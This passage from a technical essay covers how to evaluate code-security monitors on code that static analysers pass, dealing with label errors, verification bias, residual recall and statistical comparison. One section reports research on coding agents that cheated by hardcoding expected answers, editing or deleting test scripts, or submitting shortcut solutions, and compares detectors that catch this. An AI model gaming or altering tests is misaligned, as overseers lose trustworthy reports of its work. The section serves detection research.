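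Reviewers checked 57 of the improved labels by hand and found only 53 per cent correct, in a sample deliberately chosen to include many probable bugs. If every warning in that sample had been labelled a bug, 35 per cent of the labels would have been correct. The paper's more striking comparison, from 7.8 to 53 per cent, uses two different samples.

D2A suits the task Zheng and colleagues tested it on, filtering out Infer's false warnings, because every case in that task starts with a warning. It can't be used to measure how many faults a monitor catches that Infer misses, because a fault that Infer missed never becomes a candidate, even if the project's developers later found and fixed it.

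### Pass rates for AI-written code

Reports on the security of AI-written code also often rely on an analyser's results. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gives a pass rate of 55 per cent across 80 small programming tasks in four languages. Code for each task is prone to one of four flaws: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser) or log injection (in which user input forges entries in a log). Veracode determines whether the code passes using a static analyser that it also sells.

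*AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the average rate rose from 56 per cent in July to 62 per cent by October, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73 per cent. The rates for SQL injection and weak cryptography barely moved, and the rate for cross-site scripting rose by three points, so most of the gain must have come from log injection.

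A pass means that Veracode's analyser did not report the flaw that the task invites. The second version of the invoice page would pass the SQL injection task, with every customer's invoices open to every other customer. It would be a mistake to read 62 per cent as the share of AI-written code that is secure. Reading the other 38 per cent as exploitable would also be a mistake, since some of the warnings are presumably false. The trend is more informative than the level if the analyser stays the same, but a higher pass rate could mean either that models write safer code or that they have picked up forms the analyser accepts. (That ambiguity gets worse if a developer trains the coding model against the same analyser.)

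Relying on static analysis alone is common in research as well. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 earlier studies of AI-written code, and five of them did this.

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) ran into the limits of this method in *Security of LLM-generated Code*. They used CodeQL to judge Python code that seven models had written for 81 prompts. CodeQL found no instance of six of the 12 weaknesses they were looking for, and it had no query for three of those six. They then asked GPT-4o to look for the six, rather than conclude that the code was free of them. That was a reasonable way to fill the gap, but it introduces the same circularity for learned monitors. A monitor built on GPT-4o or a close relative would get credit for repeating GPT-4o's mistakes if it were tested against these labels.

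### When people check only the flagged code

At the company, somebody removed the false warnings before the labelling. That corrects the labels of the flagged changes, but nobody has checked the other 17,500, and treating them as sound leads to what medical statisticians call verification bias. If doctors order a biopsy only for patients who screen positive, they learn how many of those patients have the disease but never count the cases the test missed, so the test seems to detect every case. The company's analyser would likewise appear to catch 600 faults out of 600, although its measured precision of 24 per cent would be correct.

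In this case, every human verdict may be right. The error arises because the analyser determined which changes people reviewed, so more careful reviewing would not remove it.

Reviewing the monitor's flags as well helps only partly. With monitor A, the company would then know of 730 faults, and A's recall would be 96 per cent (700 of 730). With B, it would know of 850, and B's recall would be 59 per cent. A still looks much better, because the extra faults B finds also increase the total used to calculate its recall. But the company would correctly count the faults that only the monitor found, 130 for A and 250 for B. Reviewing flags is therefore enough for a team that wants to count added detections, but measuring recall also requires reviewing some code that nothing flagged.

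### Labels from security fixes

Many datasets take their labels from a project's history rather than from checkers. When developers publish a fix for a known vulnerability, the dataset's builders label as vulnerable every function that the fix changed. If a programmer restores the `owner` condition on the invoice page and tidies up a date-formatting function in the same commit, both functions are labelled vulnerable.

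Errors of this sort come from the way developers bundle their changes, so they favour a monitor that recognises the kind of function patches tend to touch, though not necessarily one that resembles an analyser. They are also frequent. An earlier audit by Risse and colleagues examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets and found that 39 in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul were actually vulnerable.

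*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) audited such labels on a much larger scale by running the code. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.0 rebuilds the project as it stood before and after the fix, studies the patch, and writes down how the fault could be triggered. It then tries inputs against the old version and revises them after each failure. When an input works, the agent runs it on both versions with a tool that can observe the fault, such as a sanitiser for memory errors. To confirm a label, the agent must show a violation in the run and trace it to the labelled function. To reject a label after its attacks fail, the agent must also pass seven checks, for example that the disputed line ran and that the tool could have observed the fault, and must explain from the source why the function is not to blame. Cases that meet neither standard stay undecided.

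The original labels can be wrong about which functions are vulnerable. For example, one fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable, but in three of them the developers had only added debugging messages. The fourth lacked a check on the remaining space, and the agent found an input that made it write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer.

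| | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Functions labelled vulnerable | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 |
| Label confirmed | 40% | 92% | 56% |
| Label rejected | 43% | 1% | 11% |
| Undecided or not measured | 16% | 6% | 34% |

Two reviewers judged 581 of the agent's cases without seeing its decisions, and they supported at least 90 per cent of those decisions in every group. Both reviewers were co-authors of the study and had helped to write the criteria. The agent agreed with the independent labels of Risse and colleagues on 77 per cent of the BigVul functions that it could decide, the same rate at which two groups of human auditors had agreed with each other. In most of the disagreements, the agent had triggered a fault in a function where the human auditors saw none, often because the published vulnerability lay elsewhere. The auditors were looking for the reported fault,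 while the agent was looking for any fault in the function.

The corrected labels lowered the measured precision of LineVul, a detector based on a language model for code. Zhang and Chen kept the trained model and its threshold fixed and replaced only the test set. On BigVul, precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47, while recall stayed at about 0.8 and the AUC went from 0.965 to 0.960.

Part of the fall in precision comes from the makeup of the new test set rather than from wrong labels. The set leaves out undecided functions and duplicates, so it has fewer faulty functions among a similar number of sound ones, and precision falls with the base rate. If the functions with rejected labels are left out too, precision is 0.76. Putting them back in as sound functions lowers it to 0.47. For every 100 correct flags, LineVul raises about 32 false alarms on functions that were already labelled sound in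 BigVul, and about 82 on functions whose "vulnerable" label the audit rejected. Much of what LineVul has learned seems to be which functions security patches touch.

The AUC hardly moved because the rejected functions make up only about 2 per cent of the sound ones, a rough estimate from the published accuracy, precision and recall. If LineVul scores the rejected functions as high as real faults, a faulty function will rank above a rejected one only half the time, instead of 97 per cent of the time, and the AUC will fall by about 0.02 × 0.47, or 0.01. That matches the drop from 0.971 to 0.960 when the rejected functions go back into the test set. A team that watched only the AUC would have missed that more than half of the flags were wrong.

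In a single training run, retraining on the corrected labels raised precision to 0.67 but cut recall to 0.66. The corrected labels are also incomplete, because Zhang and Chen re-examined only functions labelled vulnerable in the datasets. A function whose fault was never patched therefore generally keeps its "sound" label, and a detector that finds the fault is scored as raising a false alarm. This is the same verification bias as before, except that the patch history, rather than the analyser, determines which functions are checked.

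### Sanitisers and a model checker on the same programs

The choice of tool can determine whether AI or people appear to write safer code. Mahmud and colleagues built VulBench-CPP, a set of 8,918 C++ programs that solve 851 programming contest problems. People wrote 1,695 of them, and three open-weight models, well behind today's best, wrote the rest. Two static analysers examined every program, and run-time sanitisers monitored the programs on the public tests. The researchers also used ESBMC, a bounded model checker, which translates a program into logical formulas and searches for any input that would break a safety rule. "Bounded" means that it follows each loop for only a fixed number of rounds, here ten.

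| Checker | Flags in AI-written code | Flags in human-written code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cppcheck | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| clang-tidy | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| Sanitisers (programs that compiled) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC (programs it could decide) | 57% | 60% |

After adjustment for the task and the number of tests a program passed, AI-written code had about twice the odds of a sanitiser error, but its odds of an ESBMC error were a quarter lower. Whether AI-written code appears more faulty therefore depends on which row of the table is taken as the truth, even though each row gives a clear answer by itself.

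The sanitisers and ESBMC also flagged largely different programs. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitisers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but both flagged only 120, a Jaccard similarity of 0.07. Little of this difference is direct contradiction. Of the 537 programs that only the sanitisers flagged, ESBMC ran out of time on 290, could not process another 148, and passed 99. In one of those 99, a counter overflowed after about two billion loop iterations, far more than the ten that ESBMC follows.

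ESBMC reached a verdict on 40 per cent of the programs in the benchmark. It did so more often for human-written programs (59 per cent) than for those from any of the models. Part of the reason is that many contestants began their programs with a line that stopped ESBMC from reading them, and the researchers had to replace it. The sanitiser rates have a similar weakness because they include programs that had no tests and so could never produce an error. Among programs that ran a test, the rates were 15.5 per cent for AI-written programs and 4.3 per cent for human-written ones.

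Labels should therefore include a third value for code that the tool could not classify. If an evaluator had labelled ESBMC's timeouts "sound", a monitor that flagged those 290 faulty programs would have been scored as raising 290 false alarms.

### What independent labels cost

An evaluator who doesn't want to depend on the analyser can demonstrate faults by running the code, have experts review a random sample, or plant faults.

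| Source of labels | Cost | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit or failing test | About 20 minutes of agent time and $1.70 per function in VulValidate | Misses faults that no input triggers or no tool observes |
| Blind review of random unflagged code | About 20 minutes of expert time per change | Reviewers' mistakes, and few faults for the effort |
| Planted faults | Low, once somebody has written the recipe | Covers only faults that somebody thought of |

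A working exploit is the strongest evidence that code is faulty, because anyone can run it again. Working exploits used to be very expensive to produce. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that started from 448 published vulnerabilities and ended with 23 instances that had working exploits. Zhang and Chen's agents confirmed 20,510 labels for about $60,000 in total, but they had the patches, which showed where to look and what the developers thought was wrong. The company's new changes have no such patches, so confirming each fault would probably cost more.

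Blind review is the only one of these methods that estimates how many faults all the others have missed. Suppose experts read a random 1,000 of the 17,500 changes that the analyser let through. This would take about 325 hours at the pace of the audit that He and colleagues cite, and the experts should find about 23 faults. The company could then infer, with 95 per cent confidence, that the analyser missed between 270 and 600 faults in all, which puts its recall between 50 and 69 per cent. A would flag seven or eight of the 23 faults and B about 14. This is encouraging for B, but 23 cases are too few to measure either rate precisely.

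Reviewers' mistakes matter a lot when faults are this rare. If reviewers wrongly marked 2 per cent of the sound changes as faulty, they would add about 20 false reports to the 23 real faults. Asking them to demonstrate each fault they report helps. They also shouldn't see any checker's verdict, and the changes they review should include some that the analyser flagged, because people may read less carefully if they know that every change has passed it.

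Planting faults solves the problem of rarity. The company could take 200 sound changes, delete the condition that limits customers to their own records, keep the changes that still pass the analyser, and confirm with a test that one customer can now read another's data. The test is needed because a second check elsewhere sometimes makes the deleted one redundant. The labels are then almost certainly correct, and 200 faults give a much tighter estimate than 23.

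An estimate based on planted faults applies only to faults of that kind. All the faults in synthetic suites such as Juliet are planted. Nong and colleagues report that detectors find artificial vulnerabilities more easily than real ones, and that the ranking of detectors can reverse from one suite to another. Deleting a check to plant a fault can also leave traces, such as an unused variable, which a monitor might flag without detecting the missing check. If a language model plants the faults, a monitor built on a similar model may find them unusually easy to detect.

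Review and planting work well together. Reviewing a modest random sample shows roughly which kinds of fault the analyser misses, and planting faults of those kinds then provides enough cases to measure. If missing permission checks make up half of the faults in the sample, they should also make up half of the planted faults.

### Faults that no test triggers

A defender of static labels can reply that running the code also introduces bias, because an analyser can examine paths that no test takes. If an evaluator labels all code that passes its tests as sound, the evaluation measures how well a monitor imitates the test suite instead of the analyser.

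The reply is correct about negative labels, and the sanitiser results support it because they depend entirely on the public tests. It is a much weaker objection to positive labels. If a test shows customer 7 reading customer 8's invoice, the fault is real no matter how many others the tests missed. VulValidate makes the same distinction and does not treat a failed attack as proof that a function is sound.

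A tool that examines every path does not necessarily give better labels either. Mahmud and colleagues describe a program in which only ESBMC reported a fault. The program reads a number n and later computes n − 1, which overflows if n is the lowest value that the type can hold. No public test uses that value, and the contest's rules exclude it. Before the subtraction, the program also creates a list of n elements, and the C++ standard library throws an exception if the length is negative, so in practice the program would stop before it reached the overflow. ESBMC's flag is thus at best a warning about missing input checks. Whether that is a fault in a contest program is debatable, but most reviewers would probably call it one in a web service that accepts numbers from strangers.

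The bias is harmful if some kinds of fault are easier to demonstrate than others. Sanitisers can detect memory errors whatever the program is for, but to test for missing authorisation, somebody has to know that invoices are private. Suppose the company can demonstrate 80 per cent of the 130 faults that A adds, but only 40 per cent of B's 250, because more of B's concern permissions. The confirmed totals would be 104 for A and 100 for B, so B's large advantage would disappear. The company should therefore give the undemonstrated flags, 26 from A and 150 from B, to reviewers who don't know which monitor raised them, and report separately how many remain undecided.

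## Testing a monitor on the code that passes the checkers

Once the company has labels it can trust, it has to decide which code changes to test the monitors on. That depends on where the monitor will run in the pipeline. Medical researchers face the same choice, because doctors usually already have other tests for a disease when a new one arrives.

### Replacing, preceding or supplementing the analyser

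Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, objected that most studies of a new medical test do not compare it with existing tests. They distinguished three roles for a new test. A replacement takes over from the existing test. A triage test is done before the existing test to decide which patients need it. The Ottawa ankle rules, for example, spare patients an X-ray when a fracture is unlikely. An add-on is done after the existing tests, often only for patients in whom those tests found nothing. For example, doctors may reserve an expensive PET scan for cancer patients whose ultrasound and CT showed no distant metastases.

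The company could use a monitor in any of these roles, and whether A or B is better depends on the role. The analyser alone catches 600 of the 1,000 faults.

| Role of the monitor | Caught with A | Caught with B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replaces the analyser | 700 | 500 |
| Runs first, and the analyser examines only what it flags | 570 | 250 |
| Runs on what the analyser lets through | 730 | 850 |

*Targeted test evaluation*, a later framework for designing such studies, adds that a test's role determines which patients belong in the study. An add-on test should be tried on people who have already had the existing tests. Likewise, a monitor that will run after the analyser should be tested on changes the analyser has passed.

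### The test step by step

1. Fix the version, rules and settings of every deterministic checker.
2. Run the checkers on the whole test set, and record every finding and every failed run.
3. Split the test set into the code they caught and the code they passed.
4. Label a random sample of the passed code, and a smaller one of the caught code, without looking at any monitor's score.
5. On separate data, set each monitor's threshold so that it flags an agreed share of sound code, say 5 per cent.
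6. Run the monitors on the labelled samples. Report residual recall, the false-alarm rate and added detections, with intervals, beside the standalone recall.

To hold a checker constant, evaluators need to record more than its version number. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three releases each of CodeQL and Infer, and one setup of Semgrep, on 20,000 vulnerable and repaired snapshots of C and C++ projects. They treat the engine, its rules, the way it reads the code and its time limits as one unit, because a change in any of these can change the findings. For instance, CodeQL's 2024 rule list included a rule against using memory after freeing it, which the 2021 list lacked. Semgrep found none of the four plugin vulnerabilities in the test by Neef and colleagues, who ran it with three free rule sets and note that other rules might have found more.

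Failed runs matter because a checker that can't process the code reports nothing, just as it does when the code is fine. Semgrep reported success on all of Tang and colleagues' cases, yet 79 per cent of them had parser errors or timeouts. Such code passes the checkers in practice, so it belongs in the residual set. But the team should mark which cases had failed runs, since repairing the parser may be a cheaper way to catch the faults in them than buying a monitor.

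If the monitor needs training, each project's code should go entirely into either the training data or the test set. Otherwise the monitor may recognise a project's coding style, or a near-copy of a function from the training data.

The same clustering makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. In the SPLASH study, Rahman and colleagues found that the task explained 57 per cent of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model that wrote it explained only 6 per cent. Ten programs for one task therefore provide much less information than ten programs for different tasks. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of cases per project and ρ measures how alike cases from the same project are. If the company has 100 residual faults, ten from each of ten projects, and ρ is 0.2, they provide about as much information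 as 36 unrelated faults.

The threshold needs its own data for a similar reason. If a team tries fifty thresholds on the test faults and keeps the best, that threshold's result will be partly due to luck. The team could instead take 1,000 sound changes that passed the analyser in other projects and set the threshold so that 50 of them, or 5 per cent, score above it. It would still need to measure the false-alarm rate again in the test. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the 977 sound changes in a random sample of 1,000 would typically give a confidence interval of about 4 to 6.5 per cent.

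Rahman and colleagues chose their prompts and scoring rules using 70 per cent of the tasks, then tested them on the other 30 per cent, where the method's gain over a random choice was within two points of the main result.

### Precision on what is left

A monitor behind an analyser looks for fewer faults in almost the same amount of sound code. If q is the base rate, r the monitor's recall and f its false-alarm rate,

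precision = r·q / [r·q + f·(1 − q)]

At the company, both monitors flag 5 per cent of the 19,000 sound changes, which makes 950 false alarms.

| | A, all code | A, residual set | B, all code | B, residual set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faults present | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Faults flagged | 700 | 130 | 500 | 250 |
| False alarms | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Precision | 42% | 12% | 34% | 21% |

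Faults are rarer in the residual set, so B's precision falls even though its recall is higher there. A's precision falls for the same reason, and also because its recall drops. Reviewers would read eight of A's flags, or five of B's, to find one new fault. At the pace of the audit mentioned earlier, that is about 2.7 hours per new fault with A and 1.6 hours with B.

The table assumes that all 19,000 sound changes reach the monitor, which is true if reviewers clear the analyser's 1,900 false warnings and send those changes on. If changes the analyser has flagged never reach the monitor, it receives 17,100 sound changes and raises 855 false alarms, and precision is 13 per cent for A and 23 per cent for B.

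Both calculations also assume that the monitor raises false alarms equally often on code the analyser flags and code it passes. If 380 of A's 950 false alarms fall on the 1,900 sound changes the analyser has flagged, only 570 remain in the passed code, and A's precision there is 19 per cent. Evaluators therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate, like recall, on the residual set.

Half of B's flags would be correct if its false-alarm rate fell to about 1.3 per cent and its recall stayed the same. Raising the threshold would also reduce its recall, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1.3 per cent.

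### How many residual faults are enough

The width of an interval for residual recall depends mainly on the number of labelled faults in the residual set, however much sound code comes with them. For a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus d, the usual approximation is

n ≈ 1.96²·r2·(1 − r2) / d²

When r2 is near one half, an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points requires about 96 faults, and one of plus or minus 5 points requires about 384. The next table uses the Wilson interval, which is more accurate in small samples. Its figures apply if 2.3 per cent of the passed changes are faulty, as at the company, and the faults are independent of each other.

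| Residual faults labelled | Passed changes to read | Hours of reading | Interval for A | Interval for B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 23 | 1,000 | 325 | 16–51% | 41–78% |
| 50 | 2,200 | 710 | 21–46% | 48–74% |
| 100 | 4,400 | 1,420 | 25–43% | 52–71% |
| 200 | 8,750 | 2,840 | 26–39% | 56–69% |

About 100 faults is a reasonable target for choosing between two monitors. Finding that many only by reading randomly chosen code is a lot of work, so most teams would have to plant some.

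Bossuyt and colleagues describe a design for evaluating add-on tests with less work. Doctors give the new test only to patients whom the existing tests have cleared, and apply the reference standard only to those who test positive. With this design, reviewers at the company would count the added detections by reading at most 2,090 flags from the two monitors, which would take about 680 hours.

Those counts also give the ratio of the two residual recalls, 0.52, because both recalls have the same unknown denominator, the number of remaining faults. Bossuyt and colleagues mention a study that compared two screening tests for cervical disease this way, even though doctors examined only women who tested positive on at least one of them. The ratio is probably enough for the company to choose a monitor.

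### Comparing two monitors on the same faults

When two monitors have examined the same faults, comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores which faults each one caught. McNemar's test uses only the faults that one monitor flags and the other misses, because the rest don't show which monitor is better. It calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven.

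Suppose monitor A flags 7 of the 23 faults in the small random sample, monitor B flags 14, and 4 of the faults are flagged by both. Then only A flags 3 faults and only B flags 10. If the two monitors were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 9 per cent of the time, so the evidence that B is better is still weak, even though it found twice as many faults. With 100 faults and the same pattern, A alone might flag 13 and B alone 42, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

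The test assumes that faults are unrelated, so a team whose faults cluster should compare the monitors project by project. It also assumes that the two monitors' thresholds give the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a monitor can score better just by flagging more code, whether or not the code is faulty.

### A study that ran the analysers first

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) followed the early steps of this protocol. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three collections of security-sensitive or deliberately vulnerable code, and kept the 654 files on which neither tool reported anything. An agent built on GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, then looked for weaknesses in each file five times, and a suspicion counted if at least three runs agreed. This left 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files. A second agent, built on the same model, wrote exploits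 and ran them in isolated containers. It confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7 per cent of the 654.

Six of the confirmed weaknesses were missing authorisation, the same fault as in the second version of the invoice page. Neither analyser reported that type of weakness anywhere in the collection. The result is good evidence that a language model can find faults that these two analysers miss.

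The 12.7 per cent is not a residual recall, as Pourleyli and colleagues make clear, because nobody tested the other 419 files. Testing a modest random sample of them would have allowed a rough estimate. If a thorough examination of 100 files had found no faults, the 419 would probably include at most about 13 faulty files, and residual recall would be at least 86 per cent. If it had found faults in ten, the estimate would be 42 faulty files and a recall of 66 per cent.

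The confirmations also deserve some caution because the same model proposed and confirmed each fault, so the two agents may share mistakes. The model confirmed all 15 suspected weak random-number generators, but confirming one often means little more than showing that the generator isn't cryptographic. One collection, RedCode, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, so the overall rate describes RedCode more than ordinary code.

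The split also had the usual weakness of matching by file. One unrelated finding was enough to exclude a file, so some of the 701 excluded files may contain faults that neither analyser found.

### An activation probe on 147 vulnerabilities

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tests whether a linear probe on a model's activations can detect vulnerabilities that the model fails to report. A company could use such a probe on code from a commercial agent, since the model that reads the code need not be the one that wrote it.

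The training data were pairs of Python functions before and after a security fix. They covered four weakness types: path traversal, operating-system command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Wiryadi fed the functions to five open-weight models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. For each model he compared layers and ways of combining the activations across a function's tokens, and chose the best by cross-validation within the training data. No project appeared in both the training data and the test data.

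The main test used 147 published vulnerabilities of other types, each repaired by changing one function. The probe scored the vulnerable function and its repaired version separately, and a pair counted as correct if the vulnerable version scored higher. Guessing would get half the pairs right. Wiryadi also asked each model whether the function contained a vulnerability, with no examples, a few examples, or step-by-step reasoning first, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

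| Model | Probe, 147 pairs | Best prompt, same pairs | Probe, all 234 vulnerabilities of new types | Probe, 169 of the training types |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61% | 58% | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66% | 57% | 69% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 61% | 45% | 62% | 65% |
| Devstral-Small | 67% | 53% | 65% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63% | 56% | 67% | 66% |

The probe beat chance for every model, but not by much. The interval for the smaller Qwen model is 53 to 69 per cent. McNemar's test showed a significant advantage over the prompt without examples for three of the five models, and over the prompt with examples for four. Against step-by-step reasoning, the advantage was significant only for DeepSeek-Coder.

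The clearest result is that the models gave the same written answer, yes or no, for the vulnerable function and its repair in 72 to 97 per cent of pairs. The probability they assigned to that answer usually differed between the two versions, so a team that prompts a model should record the probability as well as the verdict.

A monitor that can pick out the vulnerable version in a pair still needs a threshold that works on a single function, because when the company's agent submits the invoice page, there is no repaired version to compare it with. Wiryadi tested a fixed threshold only on the weakness types used in training, where accuracy was 72 to 77 per cent on 152 functions. He says the main remaining step is to build a calibrated detector.

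All the comparisons are with prompts. Running an analyser on the same 147 pairs would show which vulnerabilities it already catches, and whether the probe wins on the rest. Suppose the analyser caught the vulnerabilities in 29 pairs, or 20 per cent. The smaller Qwen model's probe won about 90 of the 147 pairs, but the published win rate doesn't show how many of the 29 were among them. If all 29 were, the probe won 61 of the other 118, or 52 per cent, which is no better than guessing. If none were, it won 90 of the 118, or 76 per cent.

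There is some reason to expect a result nearer the middle. The four training types are among those that taint rules describe best, and Wiryadi left them out of the main test, so the remaining vulnerabilities are probably harder than average for an analyser. Many of the 147 may already be residual faults. However, the probes on both Qwen models did about ten points better on the training types than on new ones, and their performance on the training types adds little if a pipeline's analyser already handles injection well.

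The analyser would need the whole project, since taint tracking often has to follow data in from other functions. Its warnings would also need to be matched carefully to the vulnerability. When Tang and colleagues counted any warning in the changed files, none of their seven setups could distinguish vulnerable snapshots from repaired ones, with AUCs between 0.495 and 0.526. In one case from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned of a possible overflow both before and after the repair. The repair left the flagged line unchanged and added a check for an empty header elsewhere.

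*An In-Depth Analysis of the CodeQL Ecosystem* (Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel, 2026) uses a stricter rule that would suit these pairs. A finding counts only if it names a similar weakness, is in a file that the fix changed, is near the changed lines and disappears after the fix. Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel compare stored fingerprints to recognise the same finding in both versions, so a warning that has only moved down a few lines doesn't count as gone. Like other rules that match by line, this one may be too strict for missing checks.

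### SPLASH and flaws of omission

A monitor can add the most by catching missing checks. SPLASH, the method that compares a security review with a style review, targets them. Rahman and colleagues describe a program that hashes passwords without a salt, a random value that makes equal passwords produce different hashes. The program still returns the expected hash and passes its unit tests.

In the comparison at a 12 per cent false-alarm rate, SPLASH caught 32 per cent of the insecure programs and the analysers caught 18 per cent. SPLASH's residual recall, the share it caught of the insecure programs that the analysers missed, was therefore between 17 and 39 per cent. It was 17 per cent (14 of every 82) if SPLASH caught everything the analysers caught, and 39 per cent (32 of every 82) if they had no catches in common. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model used as a judge, flagged only 21 per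 cent at the same false-alarm rate.

SPLASH also ranks the statements in a program, and it put the vulnerable one first in 58 per cent of 4,091 insecure programs, compared with 9 per cent for a random order. Rahman and colleagues counted a statement as vulnerable only if an analyser had reported it and the program had failed its security test, so the figure covers only flaws that an analyser could locate. They acknowledge that this under-represents missing checks. The figure therefore does not show how well SPLASH locates the flaws that analysers miss, which are the ones that matter for an add-on monitor.

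A second test therefore used 808 pairs of reference programs, with the lines that differ between the insecure and secure versions as labels. SPLASH ranked a changed line first in 77 per cent of pairs, against 27 per cent for a random order. The labels did not depend on an analyser, so this test gives better evidence on flaws of omission than the first. However, the reference programs are easier targets, as the higher random score shows.

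SPLASH works best when it compares programs written for the same task. Given six attempts by one model, at least one of them secure and one insecure, it picked a secure one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a random pick and 56 per cent for picking the program with the fewest analyser findings. Its scores are less reliable across tasks. For flaws in checking digital signatures, the AUC was 0.18, so insecure programs usually got lower risk scores than secure ones. A gate on incoming changes needs one threshold for all tasks, so evaluations should report residual recall by type of fault as well as overall.

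### Three ways to catch a cheating agent

The same protocol applies to monitors that look for misconduct instead of vulnerabilities. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. This made it easy to cheat by writing the expected answers into the solution or changing the tests.

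The researchers compared two deterministic checkers with a learned monitor. For the first checker, they held back up to 30 per cent of the tests and flagged solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The second checker flagged any edit to the test files. For the learned monitor, they asked language models to judge the finished solution.

Nine problems had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers, and agents cheated far more often on those. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, using models from 2025, each attempted the other 145 problems, and five of those 435 runs involved clear cheating. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages.

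| Detector | Cheating runs found, of 5 | Found in code that passed the visible tests, of 3 | Honest solutions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden tests | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Edits to test files | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5 as judge, on Codex and Claude Code only | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judge is highly effective and that hidden tests add very little to it. That is fair for measuring how often agents cheat, but in a pipeline the visible tests run first and stop any code that fails them. They would have stopped the two extra cheats that the judge found, in which Claude had hardcoded some answers and still failed. Among code that passed the visible tests, the judge and the hidden tests found the same two cheats.

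The judge did flag three shortcut solutions by Claude that passed every test, including the hidden ones, without solving the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues class these as misbehaviour rather than cheating, but a company would still want to know about them.

The check for edited files caught one case in which Gemini had changed the test script. The hidden tests could not detect this because the solution was correct, and a judge that reads only the problem and the solution would have missed it too. In the other five cases the check flagged, Gemini had deleted the test script after its solution passed, apparently to tidy up.

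These numbers are far too small to give reliable rates. Over all problems, GPT-5 missed two of 12 known cases of cheating, which gives an interval for its miss rate of 5 to 45 per cent. The true rate may be higher than the known cases suggest, because the researchers only spot-checked runs that no detector had flagged and may have missed some cheating. Gabor and colleagues also note, citing other work, that judges may do worse on larger programs.

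### When the rules change

A sceptic could say that a residual score is out of date as soon as somebody updates the analyser. Standalone recall doesn't change with these updates, so a vendor can publish it once for all customers.

When the analyser changes, a monitor's overall score stays the same only because that score ignores the analyser. The residual score does change, but a team that has kept the verdicts for each case can recompute it without running the monitors again. Suppose the company adds a rule about queries on private tables, and the rule catches 80 of the 400 faults that used to pass. A had flagged 10 of those 80, and B had flagged 70. A now catches 120 of the remaining 320 faults, a residual recall of 37.5 per cent, and B catches 180, or 56 per cent. B's lead has shrunk from 120 detections to 60.

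Only the analyser has to run again, and it is the fast part. In Pourleyli and colleagues' study, Bandit and Semgrep took 77 seconds to scan all 1,355 files, while the agent that looked for weaknesses took ten and a half hours on fewer than half as many.

To test a monitor on the code that passes the checkers, the team needs to record the code itself, each checker's findings with their rules and locations, and any failed runs. Recording the monitor's raw score lets the team set a new threshold when the false alarms in the residual set change. Each record also needs the label, the label's source, and the case's probability of being sampled.

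That last item matters because updates can also lose detections. Tang and colleagues cite a study that ran 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 known vulnerabilities. In 21 cases, a vulnerability that one version had detected was missed after a version change. If the company has labelled only code that passed the old rules, it has no labelled examples of the faults that a weaker release will start to miss. The smaller sample of caught code provides these examples, and the team can use the recorded sampling probabilities to weight the two samples correctly.

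Stored cases can't show how either checker will do on code nobody has written yet. When the company switches to a new coding agent, the mix of faults may change even if every rule stays the same. A fresh random sample of passed code changes every few months would reveal that shift, and the old cases remain useful for telling a change in the code from a change in the checkers.

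## Whether the two kinds of checker miss the same errors

Teams often justify running several checkers by multiplying their miss rates, but the result can be too low or too high. The company's analyser misses 40 per cent of the faults and monitor A misses 30 per cent, which multiply to 12 per cent, but both miss 270 of the 1,000 faults, or 27 per cent. Monitor B misses half of all faults, and it and the analyser both miss 15 per cent, less than the 20 per cent that multiplying predicts.

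### Multiplying miss rates

If the analyser misses a share p1 of the faults, the monitor misses a share p2, and they miss faults independently, then the share that both miss is p1·p2. Independence here means that a fault the analyser has missed is as likely as any other to get past the monitor. Testing each checker alone gives p1 and p2 but doesn't show whether they miss independently.

The exact formula has a second term:

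joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The miss correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation between two checkers' results when each fault is scored 1 if the checker misses it and 0 if the checker catches it. For A and the analyser, φ is about 0.67. For B and the analyser, it is about −0.20, because B does better than usual on the faults that the analyser misses.

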